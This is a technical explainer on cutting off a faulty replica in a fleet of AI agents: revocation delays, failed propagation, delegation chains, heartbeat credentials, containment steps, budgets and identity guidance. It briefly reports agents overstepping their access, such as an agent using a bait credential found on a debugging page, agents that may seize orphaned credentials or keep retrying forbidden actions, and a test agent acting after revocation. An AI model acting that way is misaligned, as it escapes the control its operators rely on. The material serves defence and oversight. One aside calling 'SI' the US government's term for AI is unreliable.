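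*Optional Traps* (2026) reports a small test of revoking agents individually. A group of AI agents attacked a gateway baited with a fake credential. Each agent had its own signed identity, so revoking one could not affect the others. The gateway revoked three agents when they used the bait and refused all 58 of their later requests, while other agents kept their access. In another run, it revoked a legitimate agent by mistake. That agent had been given the correct key but found the fake one on a debugging page and used it instead.

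### How long the delay can be

The delay is longest when the staff have to withdraw trust in an attester, for example because someone has stolen its signing key. This stops every replica the attester vouches for, so it is not a way to stop agent-2 alone. But blocking instances one by one doesn't help if a thief can keep inventing new ones. McGuinness estimates the worst case by adding four times together. With illustrative values, the sum is:

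```
  metadata refresh interval    10 minutes
+ assertion lifetime            5 minutes
+ key cache lifetime           10 minutes
+ access token lifetime        30 minutes
= worst-case delay             55 minutes
```

The authorization server may have read the company's list of attesters just before the staff changed it, and won't read it again for ten minutes. An assertion the attester has already signed may be valid for another five minutes. The server may also keep using its stored copy of the attester's public key for ten minutes. A token it issues at the last moment then works for 30 more minutes.

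This estimate is cautious because a single incident is unlikely to involve all four delays. For example, if the server rejects all the attester's assertions as soon as it reads the new list, the total delay is at most 10 + 30 = 40 minutes.

Revoking one token or blocking one instance takes effect much sooner if the records service uses introspection. Suppose the service caches each answer for 60 seconds. In the worst case, it checks agent-2's token just before staff revoke it, so it accepts the token for another minute. The table shows how many requests agent-2 could send in each case at two a second.

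| What the staff do | Longest delay | Requests sent |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the token at a gateway that looks it up for every request | None | 0 |
| Revoke the token, and the service checks it for every request | None | 0 |
| Revoke the token, and the service caches answers for 60 seconds | 1 minute | 120 |
| Refuse new tokens and wait for a 5-minute token to expire | 5 minutes | 600 |
| Refuse new tokens and wait for a 30-minute token to expire | 30 minutes | 3,600 |
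| Withdraw trust in the attester | 55 minutes | 6,600 |

These figures assume that the authorization server applies a revocation immediately. If it runs on several machines and the revocation takes 20 seconds to reach all of them, the service could cache an "active" answer during that time. The longest delay with a 60-second cache is then 80 seconds.

The table also leaves out the time before anyone notices the problem. In the earlier example, the staff noticed the deletions after eight minutes, by which time agent-2 could have sent 960 requests. Removing the 60-second cache would prevent at most 120 further requests, so this company would gain more from noticing the problem sooner.

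### A revocation can arrive without taking effect

Large companies often have several gateways, each with its own stored copy of what every agent may do. A revocation then has to reach all of them. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide its progress into six stages:

- C0: the issuer records the revocation.
- C1: the issuer's system puts a signed message in a queue.
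- C2: a receiver acknowledges the message.
- C3: the receiver verifies and stores it.
- C4: every gateway starts refusing the agent and confirms this.
- C5: no forbidden action succeeds at any of the gateways during a stated period.

The paper argues that nobody can tell from the first four stages whether the revocation worked. Suppose every gateway applies the revocation in one case, and in another the message never gets from the receiver to one gateway. The records up to C3 are identical, but in the second case the agent can still act.

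The researchers tested this on 16 machines in Amazon's cloud. Keycloak, an open-source login system, sent each revocation to two receivers, each serving four gateways. The researchers then sent the gateways 225 calls, each of which would write a file or a database row if it succeeded. Normally the gateways refused all 225. When the researchers cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways, that receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its four gateways let through all 112 of their calls. The result was the same in 30 repetitions on each of two separate installations.

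Of the 225 calls, 112 (49.8%) got through because the design assigned that many to those four gateways. The experiment shows what happens when this connection fails, but not how often it fails in practice.

In a smaller test, an agent using GPT-4.1 mini chose its own actions, and the researchers revoked its access partway through. In 20 normal runs, it made 31 calls after the revocation, and the gateway refused them all. In 20 runs with the fault, it made 344 such calls, which all got through, and 145 of them changed a file or a database. The model is old and the agent completed few of its tasks correctly, but the test shows that a live agent can keep making changes after a receiver has stored the revocation.

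After revoking agent-2's token, the staff should therefore check the records service's log for accepted requests from instance 7d1e rather than rely only on a message that the revocation was delivered.

### What keeps running after a revocation

Even a revocation that reaches every gateway only makes a credential stop working. It leaves four things running.

After its token is revoked, agent-2's process can still read its local files, use any other credentials it holds and, unless the authorization server refuses, get a new token.

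Requests that a service has already accepted may continue too. Suppose agent-2 asked the records service to delete 10,000 records in one batch, and the service checked the token only at the start. Revoking the token doesn't stop the batch or restore the records already deleted. Staff have to cancel the batch separately.

A sub-agent with its own token can also keep working after agent-2 is cut off. McGuinness's block by issuer and subject may not catch it, because when a token has an `act` claim, both values come from the outermost actor, which here is the sub-agent. Staff have to search for agent-2's name elsewhere in the token, where McGuinness's July profile puts it.

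Finally, Kubernetes, which runs the replicas, may undo the staff's work. If they delete agent-2's Pod, Kubernetes starts a new agent-2 with a fresh token. The new replica may repeat the old one's deletions if whatever caused them is on the disk it inherits. The staff can't avoid this by reducing the set from five replicas to four, because Kubernetes would remove agent-4 instead of agent-2.

### Which sub-agents should lose access?

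It might seem safest to revoke agent-2 and everything below it. But agents can share sub-agents. Suppose agent-2 and agent-3 both use the same summariser, which in turn uses a translator run by another company:

```
company → agent-2 → summariser → translator
company → agent-3 → summariser
```

Revoking everything below agent-2 would stop the summariser and the translator, although agent-3 still needs them. If agent-3 did not use the summariser, the summariser and the translator should both lose access, but a revocation that worked only within the first company's systems would leave the translator's access in place.

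Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for such cases. Let G be the map of who has delegated to whom, and let reach(G) be all the agents that have an unbroken chain of delegation from the company. If the company withdraws the delegation e, the agents that should lose access are:

```
reach(G) − reach(G without e)
```

In the example, the company cuts off agent-2 by withdrawing its delegation to it. The summariser and translator still have a chain of delegations through agent-3, so only agent-2 loses access. If the company withdraws its delegations to agent-2 and agent-3 together, it has to calculate the effect of both withdrawals at once. If it calculated them separately, each result would leave the summariser with a chain through the other replica, and the summariser would wrongly keep its access.

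The authors tested the rule on 500 recorded runs of small workflows in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. They replayed 1,960 withdrawals of a single delegation:

| Method | Withdrawals with the right result | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke everything below the withdrawn delegation | 35.7% | Stops shared agents that another agent still authorises |
| Revoke only within one company's systems | 49.0% | Misses sub-agents at other companies |
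| VERA's rule | 100% | None |

VERA's perfect score follows from the test's design, because the authors defined the right result using the same rule that VERA applies. The other methods' errors are more informative, although the authors designed the workflows themselves. They built a prototype but did not study how long a revocation takes to reach other companies.

The rule also assumes that one valid chain is enough to authorise an agent. The summariser therefore keeps its access through agent-3, but it may be using that access to continue a harmful task from agent-2, so the staff should cancel the tasks agent-2 gave it.

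### Credentials that need a regular heartbeat

With another approach, the staff don't have to find the sub-agents at all. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes credentials that work only while the parent agent keeps signing short messages called heartbeats. For the support agent, the program that launches the replicas could be the parent:

1. The launcher signs a heartbeat every ten seconds and sends it to the replicas.
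2. When agent-2 calls the records service, it sends the latest heartbeat with a signature made with its own key.
3. The service checks both signatures and refuses the call if the heartbeat is more than 30 seconds old. It needs only its own clock and a stored copy of the launcher's public key.

If the staff stop the launcher, every replica loses access within about 40 seconds:

```
maximum heartbeat age + heartbeat interval + clock error
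       30 s           +        10 s        + clock error
```

The sum includes the interval because the service measures a heartbeat's age in whole ten-second steps. At two requests a second, each replica could send about 80 more requests within the 40-second limit. If the service's clock runs 30 seconds slow, the limit rises to 70 seconds.

Deochake built a prototype and tested it on one workstation, with five worker agents using GPT-4o mini, an old model. The test used shorter times, with a limit of 20 seconds. After the parent stopped, the workers made 48 more tool calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds that Deochake measured. At that rate, they would have made about 14,000 calls before their tokens expired.

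One-hour tokens that nobody revokes are a weak baseline, though. A records service that caches introspection results for 60 seconds would cut agents off almost as quickly as a 40-second heartbeat limit, provided the service can reach the authorization server and staff know which tokens to revoke. Heartbeats have a clearer advantage when either condition fails.

Heartbeats are less suited to stopping agent-2 alone. Deochake suggests that the parent stop sending heartbeats to that one agent. But in the published algorithm, all the children of one parent receive the same heartbeat, so agent-2 could keep working if agent-3 forwarded its copy, which the design allows as an option. The parent could reliably block one replica only if each heartbeat named the replica it was for.

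The replicas also depend on the launcher, and all five lose access if it crashes and stays down for more than about 40 seconds. Lost heartbeats have less effect. In a simulation, the service wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts when 10% of heartbeats went missing, and 1.24% when 30% did.

### Containing a replica step by step

To contain agent-2, the staff can work through these steps in order:

1. Block new tokens. The authorization server refuses to issue any to instance 7d1e. If the fault might be on its disk, the server should refuse any replacement called agent-2 as well.
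2. Revoke the tokens it already has, including refresh tokens, and check that services are refusing them.
3. Stop the process. If possible, the staff should pause it and save its memory before deleting the Pod.
4. Check its descendants. This means finding sub-agents through the names in their tokens, and cancelling any batches or tasks that agent-2 started.
5. Keep the evidence. The staff copy the logs, the saved memory and the records of issued tokens to a place where neither the replicas nor a routine clean-up can delete them.

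If the staff revoke the tokens before blocking new ones, agent-2 can request another. If they stop the process first, Kubernetes may start a replacement before the staff understand the fault, and anyone with a copy of the old token can keep using it. The saved memory may also contain tokens, so it is safer to save it after revoking them.

The order also matters if something fails partway through. Unless they use a ledger like Zhu and Wang's, which swaps versions in a single step, the staff should block the old agent-2 before allowing a new one. A crash between the two steps then leaves the company with four working replicas instead of five, which is much less harmful than a faulty agent-2 working alongside its replacement.

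During an incident, the first two steps should take seconds. McGuinness's block by issuer and subject does both at once. Deleting a token from a gateway does too, as long as nobody reruns the deployment command, which would give agent-2 a new token.

### If the service can't reach the authorization server

Introspection stops agent-2 quickly, but it makes the records service depend on the authorization server. If the connection fails, the service can either refuse every request it can't check (failing closed) or accept any token that looks valid (failing open).

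Suppose the connection is down for ten minutes and each of the five replicas sends two requests a second, or 6,000 in total. If the staff have just revoked agent-2's token, failing closed blocks its 1,200 requests but also 4,800 from the healthy replicas. Failing open lets all 6,000 through. Most outages won't coincide with a revocation, and in those cases failing closed blocks 6,000 legitimate requests for no benefit. But an attacker with a revoked token could deliberately interrupt the connection, if able to, and failing open would let them keep using the token.

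Short-lived tokens involve the same choice. If tokens last five minutes and the authorization server is down for ten, all five replicas stop because they can't renew their tokens.

Liu, Yu and Zhang compared ten ways of handling revocation in a simulation with 1,000 gateways. When revocation information could not reach 20% of the gateways, checking every request and refusing any that could not be checked reduced availability by 20%. Sending revocations directly to the gateways, with a second route for those that missed one, caused no loss of availability. With this method, each gateway wrongly accepted an average of 0.9 calls, compared with 50.5 when gateways checked a central log every ten seconds.

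When the information could not reach 50% of the gateways, the method with a second route still let through only 1.7 such calls per gateway. But it needed 9.5 messages per gateway, more than the preset limit of 8.1. These results come from simulations of simplified versions of all ten methods, so real products may perform differently.

A company can set different rules for different requests. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking what people and agents may do, sets a maximum age for each piece of status information, based partly on the risk of the transaction. The records service could accept an answer up to ten minutes old when a replica looks up a record, but require a new one before deleting anything. During a short outage, the four healthy replicas could still answer most customers' questions, and agent-2 could read records for up to ten minutes after its revocation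 but not delete them.

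## What do separate tokens make possible in running a fleet, and what do they cost?

A company may need to cut off a faulty replica only a few times a year, but it can use the replicas' separate identities day to day, for example to limit what each replica spends or to try a new model on one of them. The drawback is that it has to issue and track many more tokens.

### Spending limits for each replica and each task

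Many gateways let a company set a budget for each API key. As with rate limits, replicas with separate keys have separate budgets, so the company can limit agent-2 to $20 a day.

With a budget for each replica, one expensive conversation can use up agent-2's $20 and stop its other conversations. Microsoft therefore built TokenOps, which sets a budget for each run. A run is one task, from its first language model call to its last, including calls by any sub-agents. Every call carries a run identifier, so TokenOps can add up a run's costs even if it used several replicas or keys.

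The developers' first version had a bug that could affect any fleet. A research agent and a summarising agent ran as separate processes and shared a $2 budget, but each counted only its own spending. Together they could have spent $4 without either exceeding the limit. The developers fixed this by having both agents record their spending in a shared ledger.

TokenOps checks the run's spending before each call. At about 80% of the budget, it switches to a cheaper model and tells the agent to answer with what it has. It limits the length of the answer or stops the run if the next call could exceed the budget. A stopped run can't make further calls until an operator resumes it.

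In 27 trials, these controls reduced the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents and raised the number of runs that finished within budget from 18 to 26. The baseline runs had no controls, so a simple spending cap might have achieved some of the saving. Microsoft acknowledges that TokenOps can't verify whether an answer is correct.

Strictly checking a shared ledger slows every call, because each one must wait for a network request. By default, TokenOps reads a local copy and updates the ledger after the call, which is faster but can let spending go over the limit. Suppose a fleet has spent $99 of its $100 budget, and 100 replicas read that figure at the same moment. If each then makes a ten-cent call, the total reaches $109. The company can prevent this by having each replica reserve the money before it makes the call.

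### Why the fleet also needs a total

If each replica may send 100 requests a minute, ten replicas can send 1,000 and 100 replicas can send 10,000. Many companies add replicas automatically when demand rises, so the total can grow tenfold without anyone deciding to raise it.

Suppose the records service can handle 3,000 requests a minute and the company runs 100 replicas. It is usually better to keep the limit of 100 requests a minute for each replica and add a limit of 3,000 for the fleet than to divide the 3,000 equally. Equal division would hold each replica to 30, even when most of the others were idle. With both limits, a single faulty replica can use at most a thirtieth of the total.

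Both limits should cover sub-agents. If agent-2 could launch ten sub-agents with their own limits of 100 requests a minute, together they could send 1,100 a minute instead of 100. McGuinness also recommends limiting how quickly each account can create new instances. Otherwise someone with a stolen login could avoid the limit on one instance by starting another.

### Comparing a replica with its siblings

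All five replicas do the same job, so staff can judge whether agent-2 is behaving normally by comparing it with the other four. Suppose agent-0 to agent-4 delete 9, 10, 40, 11 and 10 records in an hour. Agent-2's count raises the average to 16, but the median is 10 because one extreme value hardly affects a median. Agent-2 deleted four times the median number of records.

Comparing replicas with each other works even when the workload changes. If every replica deletes 30 records on a busy Monday, a comparison with the previous day might raise an alarm, but one between replicas would not. The method fails when all the replicas go wrong together, for instance because a new model makes all five delete too much, so the staff also need to compare the fleet with its own past.

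False alarms increase with the size of the fleet. Suppose a healthy replica crosses the alarm threshold by chance once in 1,000 hours. Five replicas then cause about one false alarm every eight days, 100 cause 2.4 a day, and 10,000 cause 240 a day. Agent-2 may also have a good reason for its 40 deletions, such as a business customer closing 40 accounts. An alarm therefore justifies reading agent-2's log, but usually not revoking its token automatically.

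### Trying a change on one replica first

Separate identities also let a company test a new model or permission on one replica. In a Kubernetes StatefulSet, staff can restrict an update to Pods at or above a chosen ordinal, so they could update only agent-4. They could also allow only agent-4 to issue refunds and withdraw that permission without affecting the other replicas.

The rarer the fault the staff want to find, the longer the test should last. Suppose agent-4 handles 200 conversations a day. If the new model makes a serious mistake in one conversation in 20, the staff will almost certainly see one on the first day. Agent-4 will make about ten such mistakes that day, whereas five updated replicas would make about 50. But if the mistake happens once in 1,000 conversations, the chance of seeing none on the first day is 82% (0.999^200). The chance of seeing none falls to 5% after about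 15 days.

Agent-4 should also receive the same mix of customers as the other agents. If it gets mostly simple questions, the new model will look better than it is.

### An inventory with an owner and an end date

A company with thousands of credentials needs a list of what each one is for. An entry might look like this:

```
service     support-agent
instance    7d1e
owner       customer support platform team
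issued      1 December 2026, 15:00 UTC
expires     1 December 2026, 16:00 UTC
last used   1 December 2026, 15:42 UTC
```

Surace, a commentator quoted in Enterprise Security Tech, says every agent should have a human owner who approves what it can do and which systems it can reach. All five replicas can inherit the service's owner, so nobody has to choose one for each replica. South warns that a service that lets any client register itself collects large numbers of anonymous clients. Staff who find a suspicious credential belonging to one of these clients may have nobody to ask about it.

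The end date matters because credentials can outlast their replicas. If a company reduces a fleet from 100 replicas to ten, a gateway that uses random tokens may still accept the 90 unused tokens until someone deletes them. Kubernetes' bound tokens largely avoid this problem because they expire. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* warns that an agent may find such orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access than it should have.

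*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) suggests finding orphaned credentials by comparing the agents in a company's code, the agents it has deployed and the credentials it has issued. An agent that exists only in code is harmless, but a running program whose credential appears in no code needs investigation. Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which has a few customers testing its control system for agents. They have not yet connected their tool for finding agents to that system.

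### How many tokens the issuer has to supply

If N replicas each renew a token every T seconds, the issuer receives N/T requests a second. For example, 10,000 replicas send about 33 requests a second if they renew every five minutes, and about three if they renew hourly. If each replica holds separate tokens for three services, these figures triple.

An ordinary server can probably handle 33 requests a second. But if all the replicas restart together, for example after a cluster upgrade, the issuer receives 10,000 requests at once. If it can answer 200 a second, the last replica waits 50 seconds. If replicas give up and retry after ten seconds, about 8,000 send a second request while the first may still be in the queue, so the issuer wastes time on requests whose senders have stopped waiting.

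The problem can repeat at renewal. The issuer hands out the first tokens over 50 seconds, so if every replica renews exactly five minutes after receiving its token, the requests arrive in another 50-second wave. To spread them out, the company can have each replica choose a random renewal time, say between two and four minutes after it receives a token. The next wave then peaks at about 83 requests a second instead of 200, and later waves are flatter. The average load rises from 33 to about 56 requests a second, because replicas now renew after three minutes on average instead of five.

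Random renewal times don't spread out the first wave of token requests, because a new replica can't work without a token. The company can start replicas in batches and make each one wait a random, increasing time between retries.

### When the issuer fails

If the issuer fails, replicas can keep using their current tokens for a while at services that can check them without the issuer. Renewing tokens early gives the replicas more time. The table shows this for 10,000 replicas whose renewals are evenly spread.

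| Token lifetime | When replicas renew | Requests a second | Outage after which the first replicas stop | Outage after which all have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | At expiry | 33 | Almost immediately | 5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | After 2.5 minutes | 67 | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 1 hour | At expiry | 3 | Almost immediately | 1 hour |
| 1 hour | After 30 minutes | 6 | 30 minutes | 1 hour |

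If tokens last an hour and replicas renew them early, a 20-minute issuer outage would stop none of the running replicas, although new ones couldn't start. But a thief could use a stolen token for longer than if tokens had shorter lifetimes, and revocation could take longer to work. A second issuer makes outages less likely without lengthening token lifetimes, but if both issuers hold the same signing key, an attacker could steal it from either one.

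The company also has to notice when part of the system stops working. Oswal and Cadeddu report that a program meant to check their log signatures checked nothing for 50 days while its status was "ready", because the status depended on the absence of errors and an idle program produces none. A better test of an issuer is to request a token regularly and use it.

### Larger logs and more rules

Separate identities make each log entry longer. If 10,000 replicas each send two requests a second, the log gains about 1.7 billion entries a day. Adding 60 characters to each entry for the instance and token identifiers takes about 104 gigabytes a day before compression. Records of newly issued tokens take much less space. If each replica renews its token every five minutes, the fleet generates 2.9 million of these records a day, or about 1.4 gigabytes at 500 bytes each.

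Monitoring tools can be affected more, because many store a separate series of numbers for every combination of measurement and name. Twenty measurements need 20 series if the whole service shares one name, but 200,000 if each of 10,000 replicas has its own. If the names are instance identifiers and every Pod is replaced daily, the total reaches six million in a month. Using ordinals in charts and keeping instance identifiers in the logs avoids this growth.

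A replica that keeps retrying a forbidden action can also fill a log. Oswal and Cadeddu note that a person usually stops after reading an error message, but an agent may try harder. For actions it doesn't recognise, their system keeps one row for each combination of customer organisation and action type, and updates that row at each attempt. A company that wants to know which replica is retrying needs a separate row for each replica within each combination.

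Permissions also take more work if the rules name individual replicas. With 12 services, five replicas need 60 rules and 100 replicas need 1,200. If the rules name the class of agent instead, 12 are enough, plus a rule for each temporary exception, such as letting agent-4 issue refunds. Each exception should have an end date so that a later replica with the same name doesn't inherit it.

Oswal and Cadeddu's largest obstacle to adoption was the extra container that their system runs beside every agent to obtain and renew its credentials. The need for this container comes partly from their design, although they consider it unavoidable. SPIRE can serve many replicas through one helper on each machine, and Kubernetes delivers its own tokens without an extra container. Oswal and Cadeddu's system also checks every action before the agent carries it out, which delays the action by a network request,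 a policy check and a write to storage. A company can give replicas separate tokens without this check.

They also compared two agents that did the same job, one with their controls and one without. The controlled version needed several times as much code, but most of it was reusable, so the tenth agent took much less work to connect than the first.

### When an instance identifier identifies a person

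The privacy risk depends on how many people an instance serves. Each of the five support replicas serves thousands of customers, so the name agent-2 reveals little about any of them. A personal assistant serves one person, so an identifier it keeps for six months can link that person's activity across services. Suppose Alice's assistant books flights with a travel company and orders medicines from a pharmacy that delivers to a collection point. The travel company knows Alice's name and the instance identifier, while the pharmacy knows only the identifier and the medicines. If the companies compare logs, they can connect Alice's name with the medicines.

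Ending the instance after each task, as McGuinness recommends, prevents this if the two tasks use different instances. The platform could instead give each service a different identifier for the same instance and keep a table that connects them. It could still trace a faulty assistant, but the travel company and the pharmacy couldn't match their records by identifier alone. They would also need the platform's help to investigate an incident involving both. The table would be sensitive, so the platform should restrict access to it and delete old entries.

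None of this helps if the token also contains Alice's email address, as in the project-tracker example. Removing the address protects Alice only if the service doesn't need it.

Tokens can also reveal information about the platform. Under McGuinness's profile, they may include the agent's model and version, so a service that keeps old logs could work out how often the platform upgrades. McGuinness therefore wants authorization servers to pass on only the details their policy requires.

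### What public guidance asks for

Public guidance in 2026 generally asks for an identity for each agent, but rarely says whether five replicas count as one agent or five.

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on guidance that followed an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They made traceable identity one of ten principles for managing agents. They want agents to have unique, verifiable identifiers and non-transferable credentials with limited scope and lifetime. A plain bearer token is transferable, because agent-2 could send a copy to agent-3.

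The Singapore guidance does not require an identity for each replica. Its stated aim is to trace an action to the relevant agent or deployment, and a company whose replicas share the name "support-agent" can already trace the deletions to a deployment. The guidance does recommend temporary credentials for agents that companies create and destroy too quickly for permanent ones. A Chinese national standards committee has gone further by starting work on identifiers for both agent software and its instances.

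In the United States, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is preparing practical guidance on agent identity. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public whether an agent's identity information should be fixed or change with each task. It did not propose a rule for replicas. The August post criticised sharing credentials between people or agents and said agents need their own identifiers, but it did not mention replicas. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

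*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a post of 27 October, is NIST's latest statement on agents and lists ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat every agent as an accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. An agent here could mean each running copy, since a company launches each one, but Biometric Update's summary contains no explicit requirement for replicas.

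NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles, Biometric Update reports. NIST plans demonstrations and a detailed practice guide, which could settle what counts as one agent. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI, for "super intelligence", is now the US government's term for AI) shows that the project is still taking comments.

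Older rules on shared accounts let the organisation decide whether replicas share an identity. NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, allows shared accounts only under conditions that the organisation sets. Under another control, the organisation uniquely identifies the services and applications it selects. A company could select the support agent as one application and give all five replicas the same identity, or select each replica separately.
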